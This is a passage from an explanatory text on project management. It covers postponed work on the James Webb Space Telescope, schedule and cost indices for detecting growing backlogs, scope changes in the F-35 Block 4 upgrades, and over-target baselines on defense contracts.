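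Before Confirmation, the project's managers planned work for every dollar they had each year. They set little aside for problems, and when something cost more than expected, they postponed less urgent tasks. The panel considered this tolerable at that stage, because a team cannot reliably estimate the total cost of such a project until it has developed the new technology. But the managers continued this way after Confirmation, when NASA had promised Congress a cost and a date.

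NASA had received a warning about the reserves. According to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012), a review team found in April 2006 that the project's reserve was about 19 percent and would arrive too late in development. The team recommended 25 to 30 percent. NASA added money, but the budget approved at Confirmation still put most of the reserve in the later years:

| Fiscal year | Approved funding | Project's own budget | Reserve | Reserve as share of project's budget |
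|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $439 million | $376 million | $63 million | 17% |
| 2010 | $429 million | $313 million | $116 million | 37% |
| 2011 | $365 million | $191 million | $174 million | 91% |
| 2012 | $304 million | $156 million | $148 million | 95% |
| 2013 | $260 million | $135 million | $125 million | 93% |

Goddard Space Flight Center, which managed the telescope, required a reserve of at least 25 percent every year. Only the 2009 reserve seems to fall short, but the later percentages are high mainly because the project's own budget was too low. In that budget, spending fell sharply after the preliminary design review, when spending on most projects keeps rising. The budget also left out "threats", NASA's term for extra, unbudgeted work that had come up during development.

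When the panel added the known threats and a 25 percent reserve, the approved funding fell short in every year from 2008 to 2014, by $341 million in total. Even 2010, which appeared to have a 37 percent reserve, was $34 million short. NASA's leaders believed they had a 70 percent chance of launching by June 2014 for nearly $5 billion, but the panel concluded that they had no chance of doing so.

### What postponing the work cost

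The project moved $50 million to $70 million of work from fiscal year 2008 to 2009. NASA found more money for 2008, but too late for the team to do the work that year. The panel thought a 25 percent reserve would probably have made the move unnecessary.

According to the panel, postponed work typically costs two to three times as much because the delay disrupts tasks that depend on it. If a mirror support arrives six months late, for example, the project still has to pay the engineers who were going to test it. At the panel's rate, the work moved out of 2008 would have cost between $100 million and $210 million in 2009. The whole reserve that year was $63 million, so the project would have had to postpone even more work.

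This can compound quickly. Suppose a project postpones $10 million of work, each delay doubles the cost of the postponed work, and no year has spare money. The project has to find $20 million in the second year, so it postpones $20 million of other work, which costs $40 million in the third year and $80 million in the fourth. Real projects usually have some slack, so this is an extreme case, but the panel described a similar spiral on the telescope. The panel's multiple is a rough guide based on experience, not a measurement.

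Senior managers knew the project was postponing work and tacitly accepted it. The project also rated its cost "red" in its reports to NASA headquarters in seven of the nine quarters after Confirmation. NASA's leaders took this to mean that the contractor was not controlling its costs, and added money a little at a time. By the time the money arrived, new problems had used it up. The panel found that the organizations receiving the reports had no analysts to check them independently, so nobody worked out how the delays would affect the total cost and launch date.

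### The approved plans and the outcome

NASA formally approved the telescope's cost and schedule in April 2009 and replaced them twice:

| Plan | Total cost | Launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of April 2009 | $4.964 billion | June 2014 |
| Replan of 2011 | $8.835 billion | October 2018 |
| Replan of June 2018 | $9.7 billion | March 2021 |
| Outcome | About $9.7 billion, as estimated in 2021 | December 25, 2021 |

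The totals include the cost of operating the telescope after launch. Compared with the 2009 baseline, the cost nearly doubled and the launch was seven and a half years late.

The panel had also been too optimistic. It thought NASA could launch the telescope in September 2015 for about $6.5 billion if it added roughly $250 million in each of the next two fiscal years, though it acknowledged it had no time for an independent estimate. NASA accepted the panel's recommendations and prepared a new baseline with a cost over $2 billion higher and a launch three years later than the panel had estimated.

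Postponed work caused only part of the increase. The 2009 baseline was too low, so costs would have exceeded it even if the team had done every task on time. The panel did not say how much of the increase came from each cause. Spaceflight Now reported that the panel's chair, John Casani, summarized the problem as a lack of money for the required work.

Later delays came more from assembling and testing the telescope. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2018) attributed the first slip from the October 2018 launch date to parts taking longer to put together than planned. The new launch window included four more months of schedule reserve, but *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope Could Face More Delays and Cost Overruns*, an article on Space.com, reported that the contractor soon needed three more months. Another GAO report with the same title found that by October 2019 the project had used about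 76 percent of its schedule reserve and was unlikely to meet its launch date.

The pressure to postpone work continued after the 2011 replan. GAO warned that the main contractor was using up its cost reserves for fiscal years 2014 and 2015 so quickly that it might have to defer work again.

### How the pile grows

A growing pile of deferred work can be hard to see. Suppose a team has 100 tasks to finish in five months. The baseline schedules 20 a month, but the team finishes only 14. At the start of each month, it adds the late tasks to that month's forecast and expects to catch up.

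Two measures from NDIA's *A Guide to Managing Programs Using Predictive Measures* (2021) describe the team's progress:

- Baseline execution index = all tasks finished so far ÷ all tasks due so far in the baseline
- Current execution index = tasks forecast for the period that finished in it ÷ all tasks forecast to finish in the period

The baseline index measures the team's pace against the approved plan, while the current index measures a month's work against what the team expected at the start of that month.

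| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late tasks carried over | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| New tasks due | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tasks forecast for the month | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Tasks finished | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Baseline execution index | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Current execution index | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

After three months, the team has finished 42 of the 60 tasks due. To finish the remaining 58 in the last two months, it would have to complete 29 a month, more than twice its pace so far. A manager might miss this because the baseline index is low but steady, which suggests that the team is behind but not getting worse.

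The falling current index shows that the team's forecasts are becoming less realistic. NDIA suggests treating values below 0.75 as a caution and below 0.70 as a serious problem, and says low values may point to a growing bow wave. Cassidy (2025), in *Show Me The Schedule Metrics*, recommends the same index to managers who feel reassured because their team reports every schedule change. The index shows whether the team then carries out its revised plans.

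The baseline index becomes misleading near the end of a project. If the team keeps finishing 14 tasks a month, it will finish the project in month 8. By the end of month 7 it will have completed 98 of the 100 tasks, for an index of 0.98. That counts as slightly behind plan on NDIA's suggested scale, although the project is already two months late.

A team can also raise the baseline index by doing easy tasks early. If it finished 14 of the first month's 20 tasks and six simple ones from month 5, the index would be 1.00, even though six possibly harder tasks were late. The current index would still be 0.70 because it counts only tasks forecast for that month.

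But the current index can be high on a project that is badly behind. If the team forecast 14 tasks a month and finished them all, the index would be 1.00. The forecast would be accurate, but it would show the project ending in month 8. Managers therefore need both measures and the forecast finish date.

### Comparing the required pace with the past

Another way to detect deferred work is to compare the work left with the work the baseline scheduled for the time left. *Predictive Analytics* (2022), a presentation from the National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency that builds spy satellites, does this with a "to-complete" index. In its example, 58 tasks are left after three months, but the baseline scheduled 40 for the remaining time, so the index is 58/40, or 1.45. The agency treats anything above 1.10 as a sign of an optimistic forecast.

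The Department of Energy's *Compliance Assessment Governance (CAG) 2.0* (2022) applies a similar test to cost forecasts. It divides the budgeted value of the remaining work by the forecast cost of that work and compares the result with the cost performance index to date. If the two differ by 0.10 or more, the contractor must justify or update the forecast.

Suppose each of the 100 tasks has a budget of $10,000, and the team has spent $600,000 to finish 42 of them. Its cost performance index is $420,000 / $600,000, or 0.70. If the manager still forecasts a total cost of $1 million, the team must do $580,000 worth of work with the remaining $400,000, which requires an index of 1.45. The manager would need a very good reason to expect the team to become twice as efficient.

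The National Reconnaissance Office describes a program on which monthly figures gave an earlier warning than cumulative ones. The share of planned tasks finished in the month they were due signaled a schedule problem in December. The cumulative cost figures gave no warning until the following June, and the cumulative schedule performance index never fell below 0.96 in the year to September.

This is one example, chosen to illustrate the method. The agency also worked with the Naval Postgraduate School to find thresholds that predict a major delay or restructuring within 6 to 12 months, using data from naval aviation programs. One warning sign is that, on a six-month average, at least 80 percent of the tasks a team finishes are more than 30 days late. The presentation does not include a false-alarm rate for these thresholds, which a manager would need to know before relying on them.

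### Hiding late tasks in a planning package

Rolling-wave planning gives a manager a place to hide the pile. Suppose the control account in the example continues after month 5 with other work. At the end of month 3, the manager takes the 18 late tasks out of the detailed schedule and puts their $180,000 into a planning package several months away. The figures would change like this:

| | Late tasks left in the schedule | Late tasks moved to a planning package |
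|---|---|---|
| Tasks due by the end of month 3 | 60 | 42 |
| Tasks finished | 42 | 42 |
| Baseline execution index | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Schedule variance | −$180,000 | $0 |
| Tasks forecast for month 4 | 38 | 20 |
| Current execution index if 14 finish in month 4 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

The team has done no additional work and the account's total budget is unchanged, but the 18 tasks are now one line in the schedule. If the manager did this every month, the planning package would contain 30 tasks by the end of month 5, and the baseline index would still be 1.00.

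Under the Department of Defense's 2019 guide, the late tasks do not belong in a planning package because they already had dates, budgets and measures of progress. The guide describes converting planning packages to work packages, but not the reverse. Once a work package exists, the contractor must limit further changes to its scope, schedule and budget. The guide also says managers should not use internal replanning to "mask legitimate variances".

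The tasks were due in months 1 to 3, so removing them would also violate the limits on retroactive changes and the freeze on the current month. Software could look for the same maneuver by comparing each month's schedule with the previous month's and listing every work package that disappeared before it was finished.

These rules are less effective against a manager who acts early. In month 1, with only the first two months frozen, a manager who saw the team finishing only 14 tasks could move six of the 20 due in month 3 to a later planning package. The next month, the manager could do the same with month 4. Each change would look like ordinary replanning, and a reviewer would have to ask why the tasks moved in order to tell the difference.

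### When postponing work is justified

Teams often have good reasons to postpone a task. The 2019 guide allows internal replanning when problems have made the technical approach unrealistic, or when a different order of work or engineering method would be more efficient. If the satellite's battery needs a new cooling plate, for example, the team should probably postpone vibration tests of the old design, because it would have to repeat them on the new one.

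The manager can ask whether they would postpone the task even with enough money and people. They would still postpone the vibration tests. If a task is postponed only because the team has fallen behind or the year's budget has run out, the project is short of resources, and the manager should recalculate the total cost and finish date.

The two reasons were mixed in the telescope project. The project delayed work on the spacecraft, the part that carries the telescope and supplies its power, to concentrate on more difficult technology. Starting with the difficult technology is a sensible way to reduce risk, but the panel concluded that the delay was really another way to fit the work into too small a budget. The delay also meant that the spacecraft's designers would probably have to solve most of the problems of fitting everything together, because the other parts were further along.

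A manager who postpones work because of a shortage can still be honest about it by telling the customer which tasks have moved, why, and how much the move adds to the total cost. Removing the original dates, or describing late work as always planned for later, would conceal the postponement. NASA's managers did not hide that they were postponing work, but year after year they presented a total cost and launch date that did not reflect it.

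Keeping each task's original baseline date in the schedule makes the difference easier to see, because a reviewer can count how many tasks have moved and how often. One group of tests that moved once after a design change is probably not a concern. If a third of each month's tasks move to a later month, the team is behind, whatever reason the manager gives for each delay.

### Late work between milestones

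A plan that records only milestones can hide a bow wave even if no one changes the plan. If the only milestone for the 100 tasks is finishing them by the end of month 5, the team could fall 18 tasks behind by month 3 and 30 behind by month 5 before the plan showed a delay.

Adding a milestone at the end of month 3 helps only if it requires all the work due by then. Suppose it is a design review that depends on 40 of the 60 tasks. A team that can finish 42 will naturally do those 40 first and pass the review on time. The 18 late tasks, perhaps documentation and tests of spare parts, will not affect any milestone until much later.

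The telescope's reviews had a similar gap. The project held a critical design review for the whole mission in April 2010, but six months later the spacecraft's design review was still months away. After the 2011 replan, NASA planned only one independent review of the complete system, about 13 months before launch. GAO recommended an additional, earlier review of assembly and testing, when there would be more time to fix any problems.

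The Department of Defense's guide requires long work packages to have interim milestones that represent measurable technical progress. In the example, the manager could set a milestone each month and list the 20 tasks it requires. The team would finish only 14 of the first 20, and the manager would discover the problem after one month instead of five.

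## F-35 Block 4 and the line between added detail and added scope

NASA postponed work on the James Webb Space Telescope but kept the telescope itself largely the same. In the F-35 fighter program, the Pentagon changed what it planned to deliver as well as when. Block 4 is a set of upgrades to the aircraft, including new weapons, better radar and collision-avoidance technology. The program office added, removed and postponed upgrades while engineers were already developing Block 4, so the costs and completion dates in successive plans cover different work.

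Any team that plans in waves can make a similar change by accident, because adding detail to a coarse block of work can change what the block contains. If the contents grow without control and nobody adjusts time, cost and resources, that is **scope creep**. PMI's definition covers both product scope, meaning the features of the result, and project scope, meaning the work needed to produce it. A customer who orders an extra feature and agrees to pay for it, as with the battery's low-temperature test, expands the scope without causing scope creep.

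### How the plan changed

In 2018, the program office reported that it would deliver 66 upgrades, which it calls "capabilities", by 2026. Most of the table's later figures come from GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), and the last row comes from the program head's statement to a Senate subcommittee.

| Date | Planned capabilities | Estimated cost | Completion | Separate baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
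| Original plan | 66 | $10.6 billion | 2026 | None |
| 2021 | – | $16.5 billion | – | None |
| December 2023 | Under review | No new estimate | – | Congress orders one |
| May 2024 | Revised list | No new estimate | 2029 | In preparation |
| September 2025 | Some of the 66, plus some later additions | Unknown | 2031 at the earliest | Documents due that fall |
| June 2026 | 55 | Not given | Not given | Not stated |

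GAO calls the $10.6 billion an original baseline, but the Pentagon managed Block 4 as part of the whole F-35 program, without separate cost and schedule targets. Block 4's estimated cost had risen by $5.9 billion by 2021. That was 56 percent of its original estimate but only about 1.5 percent of the F-35 program's $396 billion baseline from 2012, so anyone who looked only at the program's total could easily have missed it.

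Congress and GAO repeatedly argued that Block 4 was large enough to be its own acquisition program, according to The Strategist's *Where the F-35 program stands*. The program office instead ran it under Continuous Capability Development and Delivery, a principle it adopted in 2019 that reflected the enthusiasm for agile methods at the time. In December 2023, Congress ordered the Pentagon to manage Block 4 as a major subprogram, with its own measures of cost, schedule and performance. A few months later, Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, then head of the program, told Congress that "we have signed ourselves up to pipedreams".

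The program office expected to finish the documents for the new subprogram in the fall of 2025. GAO's next annual report, dated June 25, 2026, might have shown whether it did, but the Pentagon blocked its release. Only the title is public, though the four congressional defense committees received the full text, according to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). Britain also flies the F-35, but Allison (2026), in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, reported in September that its defense ministry had not seen the report.

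Schmidt's successor, Masiello (2026), promised in *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* to deliver "all 55 Block 4 Capabilities" but gave no total cost or completion date.

### A test for scope changes

Elaboration specifies how a team will produce an approved deliverable. A scope change alters what the team has to deliver or what the customer has to accept. To tell them apart, a reviewer can compare the old and new plans and ask two questions:

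- Could the customer now reject a result that it would have had to accept before?
- Would the customer now have to accept a result that it could have rejected before?

If the answer to either question is yes, the scope has changed. When the satellite company's battery manager decided to measure assembly progress with three inspections, both answers were no, because the customer would receive the same battery. The extra test at a lower temperature was a scope change because the customer could now reject a battery that failed it. If the company dropped its vibration tests and the contract's vibration requirement, the customer might have to accept a battery it could previously have rejected.

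The test does not depend on cost. Assembling the trial battery cost $50,000 more than planned but did not change what the company had to deliver. Conversely, a manager could change the scope without changing the budget by replacing one feature with another of equal cost.

Whether a change adds detail or scope may also depend on whose approval is being considered. The battery's cooling plate did not change what the customer had to accept, but the program manager had approved a control account without one, so the plate was added scope within the company. The company therefore has to apply the test at each level that approved the plan.

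### Capabilities defined more exactly

If the approved plan includes a collision-avoidance system, choosing its software and planning its test flights would be elaboration. Deciding that it only has to work in daylight would be a scope change, because the Pentagon would have to accept a system that fails at night.

The aircraft's new radar, the APG-85, is harder to classify because it needs a lot of cooling. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 hearing, *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly said that the aircraft had about 30 kilowatts of cooling and that the radar seemed to need about 62 for its full capability. Masiello replied that Block 4 as a whole would use all 32 kilowatts available. He expected an engine upgrade in 2031 to add a little more cooling, and a larger cooling upgrade to follow a few years later.

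If the Pentagon approved a radar that works within 32 kilowatts, the engineers are only working out how to deliver that radar, but if it approved the radar's full performance, the program has postponed part of an approved capability. Kelly asked what the radar could do without full cooling, and Masiello left the details for the closed session.

### Capabilities added

An added capability is a scope change under the test, since the customer can reject an aircraft that lacks it. GAO reports that the program office added capabilities but doesn't say how many. It attributes the $5.9 billion increase in Block 4's cost to expanded scope, development delays, upgrades to testing and laboratories, and the lack of a sound business case, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

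A rough calculation suggests that added capabilities were not the main cause of the cost increase. The original plan averaged about $160 million per capability, so it would take about 37 additions at that price to explain the whole increase. *F-35 Fighter Program Faces Further Delays*, an article from the National Guard Association (NGAUS), counts "over 75 enhancements" in Block 4, about ten more than the original 66. But capabilities may differ greatly in cost, and the association may count them differently from GAO.

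It is less clear whether the additions were scope creep. The program office chose them, the cost estimate rose, and the completion date moved later, so the additions were not entirely uncontrolled. But as of September 2025, the Pentagon had not updated Block 4's cost estimate since 2021, although it had continued to change what the upgrade included.

The Pentagon did count some of the extra cost in its estimate for acquiring the whole F-35 fleet, which rose by $43 billion between December 2022 and December 2023. Program officials attributed recent increases largely to greater Block 4 scope and the rising cost of Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), the new hardware and software that many Block 4 capabilities need. The revised estimate reflected the added scope, but it did not show how much Block 4 had grown compared with its own original plan.

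### Capabilities dropped or postponed

Dropping a capability also changes the scope, but it is not scope creep, which covers only expansion. In 2023, the program office began reviewing which capabilities it could realistically deliver. It planned to remove those the armed forces no longer needed and to postpone others, including those requiring an upgraded engine, to later programs it had not yet defined.

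Postponing a task within the same approved plan changes only the schedule, but moving it into an undefined future program also removes it from the approved scope, because no one is now committed to delivering it. The 2031 date therefore applies to a smaller product than the 2026 date did. A Pentagon-commissioned review team concluded in 2024 that many Block 4 capabilities would not reach the fleet until the mid-2030s.

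The public figures do not show how much smaller the product is. If each source counts capabilities in the same way:

66 + capabilities added − capabilities removed or postponed = 55

With no additions, the program has removed or postponed 11 capabilities. With ten additions, the number would be 21.

Masiello told the subcommittee that the program had fielded 22 "of the original requirements". Those 22 would be 33 percent of the original 66 requirements but 40 percent of the current 55. A program that measures progress only against its current list can raise the percentage by shortening the list.

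The sources also differ on what remains in Block 4. In 2025, program officials told GAO that they would limit Block 4 to capabilities that did not depend on engine and cooling upgrades. At the 2026 hearing, Masiello described those upgrades as essential to Block 4's full capabilities. The program may have restored some postponed capabilities, or Masiello may have been including capabilities beyond the approved list.

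A dated list of approved capabilities would probably settle both questions, but officials could not give GAO one in May 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New F-35 JPO Director Takes Over at Key Moment for Program* describes an amendment by Representative Seth Moulton that directed the program office to report the planned capabilities by February 1, 2026. The amendment stated that the initial elements of Block 4 had already been "downscoped" to meet urgent needs in an acceptable time.

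### When almost any detail fits

The test needs a reasonably clear deliverable. Suppose the satellite company's plan contains a $400,000 package called "support the customer's launch", with no further description. This could mean sending two engineers to the launch site for two weeks or keeping a full team there for three months. Nobody can say whether a detailed plan changes what the customer must accept, because that was never defined.

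The vague wording in the contract could let the company do very little and claim to have finished, or let the customer ask for more and claim that the package had always included it. Both might have preferred that wording when they signed, since it let them avoid a difficult negotiation.

GAO reported in 2023 that the F-35 program had not fully defined how much power and cooling the aircraft would need in future. GAO's 2024 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, still listed undefined requirements among the risks of modernizing the system. A work package called "improve cooling" could have covered either a few extra kilowatts or more than double the current capacity. At the 2026 hearing, Masiello gave a requirement of 62 to 80 kilowatts. Setting that range was a scope decision because it ruled out systems that would have satisfied "improve cooling".

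The budget can be a weak clue to what people originally meant. If the customer's interpretation of launch support would cost $2 million, a $400,000 budget was probably not meant to cover it. But the company may have guessed the budget or set it too low.

A safer rule is to treat the first precise definition of a vague package as a scope decision and send it to whoever approved the package. The trial battery's planning package did not need this step, because the contract already specified what the battery had to do. For launch support, the company should agree with the customer on the expected result before dividing the money among tasks. This adds an approval, but a disagreement is much easier to resolve before anyone has hired the team.

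### Limits that do not require a task list

A planner can put clear limits on distant work without knowing its steps. **Acceptance criteria** are measurable conditions that the result must meet. For launch support, the company might promise to have two engineers at the site for the last 14 days and to hand over the battery with at least a 95 percent charge. The manager can decide later who will travel and how to charge the battery.

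**Exclusions** state what the package does not cover. The company could exclude the cost of any launch delay longer than five days and support after the satellite separates from the rocket. Exclusions are most useful for things a reasonable customer might assume were included.

The company should also be able to trace every task to an element of the work breakdown structure. A task with no matching element may be added scope, and an element with no tasks may be work that was forgotten or dropped. This check is easy to automate, but it depends on how well the planners wrote the elements. If an element says only "launch support", a manager could link almost anything to it, including a training course for the customer's staff. The acceptance criteria and exclusions would show that the course was not part of the agreement.

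The F-35 program shows why these records need to cover acceptance as well as features. Delays to TR-3 could have left more than 100 finished aircraft parked at Lockheed Martin, the main contractor. In July 2024, the program began provisionally accepting aircraft that could not yet fight, and the armed forces used them for training. The program withheld about $5 million per aircraft and agreed to release part of the money when Lockheed Martin met criteria such as showing that the weapons worked.

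By May 2025, the program had accepted 174 of these aircraft, so it would have withheld about $870 million if it had not yet released any of the money. The planned capabilities had not changed, but the Pentagon was temporarily accepting aircraft without all of them. Because the program tied payments to stated criteria, the contractor was still obliged to deliver the missing capability.

The program handled other deviations less well. When an aircraft does not fully meet its specifications, Lockheed Martin can submit a "major variance request" to deliver it anyway. The program can require a later fix, or accept the deviation permanently in return for a concession such as a lower price. In March 2025, 475 of the 830 separate requests were still open, some after 15 years. Officials had details of each one, but GAO found that the costs and repair plans were spread across hundreds of documents,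 so the program did not know the total risk or cost of the deviations.

### Leaving room to learn

Strict scope control can prevent a team from using what it learns. By the 2023 review, some of Block 4's original capabilities no longer met the armed forces' needs, so keeping to the 2018 list would have meant paying for them anyway. If every change takes months to approve, engineers may continue with a design they know is wrong, or change it without telling anyone.

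Agile teams usually respond to this by fixing the time and budget and letting the scope vary. They rank possible features by priority, and when the product owner adds an urgent one, less important features of about the same size move down the list or come off it. In Scrum, a widely used agile method, the team can renegotiate the details of its current cycle with the product owner, but it does not make changes that endanger the cycle's goal or lower the standard for finished work. Scope changes still need a decision, but someone who works closely with the team makes it, and a bad choice may waste only a few weeks.

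Although GAO criticized Block 4's growing cost and delays, it recommended that the F-35 program make more use of repeated cycles of design, testing and production.

Block 4's problems are weak evidence against agile methods, because the program did not keep time and budget fixed. It added capabilities while its cost rose and its completion date slipped. But it does show where agile methods are hard to use. The Strategist argues that Block 4 had too many subprograms to manage this way, especially since many depended on each other. Teams can exchange features freely only when the features are fairly independent. Many Block 4 capabilities needed TR-3, which was about three years late, so replacing one of them with another would not have avoided the delay.

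Masiello told the subcommittee that the program was moving from software releases tied to events to releases on predictable dates. This is closer to the agile approach, since a capability that is not ready can wait for a later release. However, the program could then meet every release date while repeatedly postponing difficult capabilities, creating another bow wave. It could make these delays visible by reporting after each release how many of the originally approved capabilities it had delivered, and by listing additions, removals and postponements separately.

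## Over-target baselines when a defense contract cannot meet its plan

The F-35 program kept changing what Block 4 would deliver. Even if a contract's scope stays the same, it can have far too little budget or time left to finish the work. Its earned value figures then become much less useful to the people doing the work.

Suppose the satellite company has budgeted $350,000 for fitting the flight battery, but everyone now expects it to cost $500,000. Halfway through, the team should have earned $175,000 and spent $250,000, for an expected cost variance of −$75,000. If it has actually spent $270,000, the variance is −$95,000. The extra $20,000 is a new problem that the manager might still be able to fix, but it is easy to miss inside a large variance that was mostly expected. With a budget of $500,000, the team would have earned $250,000 by this point, and the variance would be −$20,000, which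 is just the new overrun.

This is the main argument in GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules* for replacing such a plan. In the replacement procedure, called **formal reprogramming**, the contractor replans the remaining work, with the customer's approval, to a total budget or end date beyond what the contract allows. If the new budget exceeds the contract's, the result is an **over-target baseline**, and if the new dates run past the contract's, it is an **over-target schedule**. Either can occur alone, but extra time usually costs money, so an over-target schedule nearly always comes with an over-target baseline.

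Neither changes the contract. The contractor still owes the same work by the original dates and still faces any penalty for being late.

### Signs and tests

The main guidance is the Department of Defense's *Over Target Baseline and Over Target Schedule Guide* (2012). According to NDIA (2017), it began with a working group of agencies, contractors and consultants formed in 2002 to collect all the existing advice in one document. The group published its handbook in May 2003, and the Pentagon adopted the guide in December 2012. The Department of Energy (2015) also follows it.

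No newer edition seems to have replaced the 2012 guide. The Department of Defense still listed it as current guidance in May 2026, without mentioning a later version. A March 2025 government briefing, *Over Target Baseline/Schedule Overview* (Bembers, 2025), also relies on the 2012 text.

The briefing contains a notional contract with a total target cost of $201 million and an eventual overrun of $40 million. It doesn't give earned value figures for this contract, so suppose that the work was meant to take 48 months and that after 24 months the figures are:

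- Baseline: $201 million, including all the management reserve, which the program manager has already released
- Planned value: $111 million
- Earned value: $101 million
- Actual cost: $116 million
- Forecast cost of the remaining work: $120 million, plus $5 million for a new reserve
- Forecast finish: month 54

The most important test in the 2012 guide compares the forecast cost of the remaining work with its budget:

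projected growth = (estimate at completion − actual cost) ÷ (total budget − earned value) − 1

Without the new reserve, the estimate at completion is $236 million, so the growth is 120/100 − 1, or 20 percent. The formula excludes past overspending. If the remaining work were going to cost exactly its budget of $100 million, the growth would be zero despite the $15 million already overspent, and the old baseline would still be a good way to measure that work.

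The guide's numerical tests, applied to this contract, are:

| Test | A reset may be worthwhile if | Example contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cost growth on remaining work | More than 15% | 20% |
| Growth in total duration | More than 10% | 12.5% |
| Work completed | More than 20% | 50% |
| Time left | At least 18 months | 30 months |

Putting a new baseline in place can take half a year, so 18 months leaves at least 12 months to use it. GAO accepts a year and adds an upper limit of 85 percent complete, since by then managers have little time to affect the final cost. Neither source explains the 15 percent threshold for cost growth. The department treats all these figures as rules of thumb to consider together, along with whether better information would be worth the cost of replanning.

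Warning signs can appear before a contract reaches these thresholds. The contractor may release its management reserve early and often, leaving none for unexpected problems. Work packages may have no budget left, and forecasts of the final cost may be lower than the amount already spent. There may also be a large gap between past efficiency and the efficiency a forecast requires. The example contract has a cost performance index of 0.87 so far and would need 1.18 on the remaining work to finish within $201 million.

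### The twelve steps

The contractor starts the process because its managers need a usable plan. Under the current contract clause in the Department of War's *Class Deviation*, it must ask the government's contracting officer for approval. The contractor must include a rough projection of the growth and a timetable, and state whether it will keep its old variances. The government should acknowledge the request within about 30 days, but the clause sets no deadline for a decision.

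The 2012 guide divides the work into twelve steps, some of which can overlap:

| Step | Contractor | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents why the plan no longer works and prepares a timetable for replacing it | Sets out its expectations |
| 2 | Requests approval to proceed | Decides on the request |
| 3 | Lists the remaining work | Reviews and agrees the scope |
| 4 | Builds a new master schedule and assesses its risks | Sets an acceptable probability of finishing on time |
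| 5 | Checks the schedule's logic and durations | Reviews and accepts the schedule |
| 6 | Tells control account managers how to replan and how to treat old variances | Receives the instructions |
| 7 | Revises detailed schedules and estimates the remaining cost | Agrees the scope, schedule and resources behind the estimate |
| 8 | Enters the estimates in its earned value system | – |
| 9 | Checks the new figures with each account manager | Reviews and accepts the estimate |
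| 10 | Makes the approved estimate the budget for the remaining work | – |
| 11 | Makes final corrections | Takes part in a final review |
| 12 | Senior managers commit to the plan | Senior managers commit to the plan |

Bembers organizes the customer's involvement around four meetings. The first settles the remaining scope and what will count as finished. The second covers the schedule's assumptions, its critical path and the results of the risk assessment. At the third, the two sides compare the cost estimate with actual costs so far and with the people and materials the schedule requires. The last is for checking that the contractor has set up the agreed baseline.

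Settling the scope before estimating costs prevents wasted work, because account managers might otherwise price a different job from the one the customer expected. If the customer wants something new, the contractor has to track it separately as a contract change rather than add it during the scope review. This avoids the confusion of the F-35 figures.

In step 4, the contractor calculates the probability of finishing by the proposed date. The customer normally asks for 50 to 80 percent. If the customer wants the satellite by month 50 but the assessment gives only a 20 percent chance, the contractor should look for another way to do the work. If there is none, the guide recommends changing the date or reducing the scope. The assessment is still compulsory, according to the Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

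Step 10 allows the contractor to resume planning in waves, following its usual procedure. The estimate must still cover all the work, and each package needs a realistic budget, because an underfunded planning package would probably lead to another reset.

Replanning can take months, and the customer needs information in the meantime. GAO's *Key Steps of the Overtarget Budget-Overtarget Schedule Process* recommends reporting against the old baseline until the new one is ready. The 2012 guide lets the contractor ask to report less, as long as it keeps reporting actual costs. However, the department's answers to common questions state that only a contract modification, not reprogramming, can change earned value requirements, so an informal agreement to suspend reports may not be enough.

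If the government refuses the request, it can propose a smaller scope or ask what would have to change to meet a particular date or cost. The contractor can also keep the old budget and apply a factor to it. The example contract has a $100 million budget for work expected to cost $120 million, so a team performing exactly as forecast would have an index of 0.83 on the remaining work. The manager could treat 0.83 as normal and investigate anything lower.

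### Budget totals and the contract price

Budget totals that were equal before an over-target baseline differ afterward. The contract budget base is the negotiated cost plus the estimated cost of authorized work that the two sides have not yet priced. If the example contract has no unpriced work, its base is $201 million.

The **total allocated budget** is the sum of all the contractor's budgets, including the reserve. It normally equals the contract budget base. After the reset, it could total $241 million, with $116 million for past work, $120 million for remaining work and $5 million of reserve. The $40 million above the contract budget base is the **above-target budget**. Like any budget in earned value management, it does not provide money.

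The type of contract determines who pays for the overrun. Under a cost contract, the government generally pays, so it needs early warning and may have to find more money or reduce the scope. A fixed-price incentive contract has a ceiling price, and the contractor pays all costs above it. The new budget can therefore exceed the ceiling without increasing what the government owes.

In Bembers's example, the contractor submits a separate proposal for funding the overrun, preferably after the reset. Once the two sides have negotiated it, a contract modification adds the $40 million:

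| | Before | After the modification |
|---|---|---|
| Total target cost | $201 million | $201 million |
| Cost overrun | – | $40 million |
| Current total cost | $201 million | $241 million |
| Target fee | $2 million | $2 million |
| Award fee | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total contract value | $213 million | $253 million |

Because the overrun has its own line, the target cost and the contract budget base stay at $201 million. The dollar amount of the fee also stays the same, so the fee falls from 6 percent of the total cost to 5 percent. The contractor recovers its extra costs but earns no profit on them.

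Annunziato (2012), in *Successful Implementation of an Over Target Baseline/Schedule from a Government Perspective*, explains that the government assesses compliance and fees against the original budget. Humphreys & Associates reported that a Defense Contract Management Agency official confirmed in 2015 that an over-target baseline could not push a contract above the value at which the agency monitors earned value systems.

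### What happens to the old variances

The contractor and the customer also have to decide whether the new plan should start with zero variance. A **single point adjustment** removes the accumulated cost variance, schedule variance or both at one date. The most common version sets planned value and earned value equal to actual cost. It leaves actual cost unchanged because that figure has to match the accounting records.

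The figures for the example contract, in millions of dollars, show how the choice affects the budget:

| | Before the reset | Both variances removed | Only schedule variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned value | 111 | 116 | 101 |
| Earned value | 101 | 116 | 101 |
| Actual cost | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Cost variance | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| Schedule variance | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget for remaining work | 100 | 120 | 120 |
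| Management reserve | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total allocated budget | 201 | 241 | 226 |
| Above-target budget | 0 | 40 | 25 |

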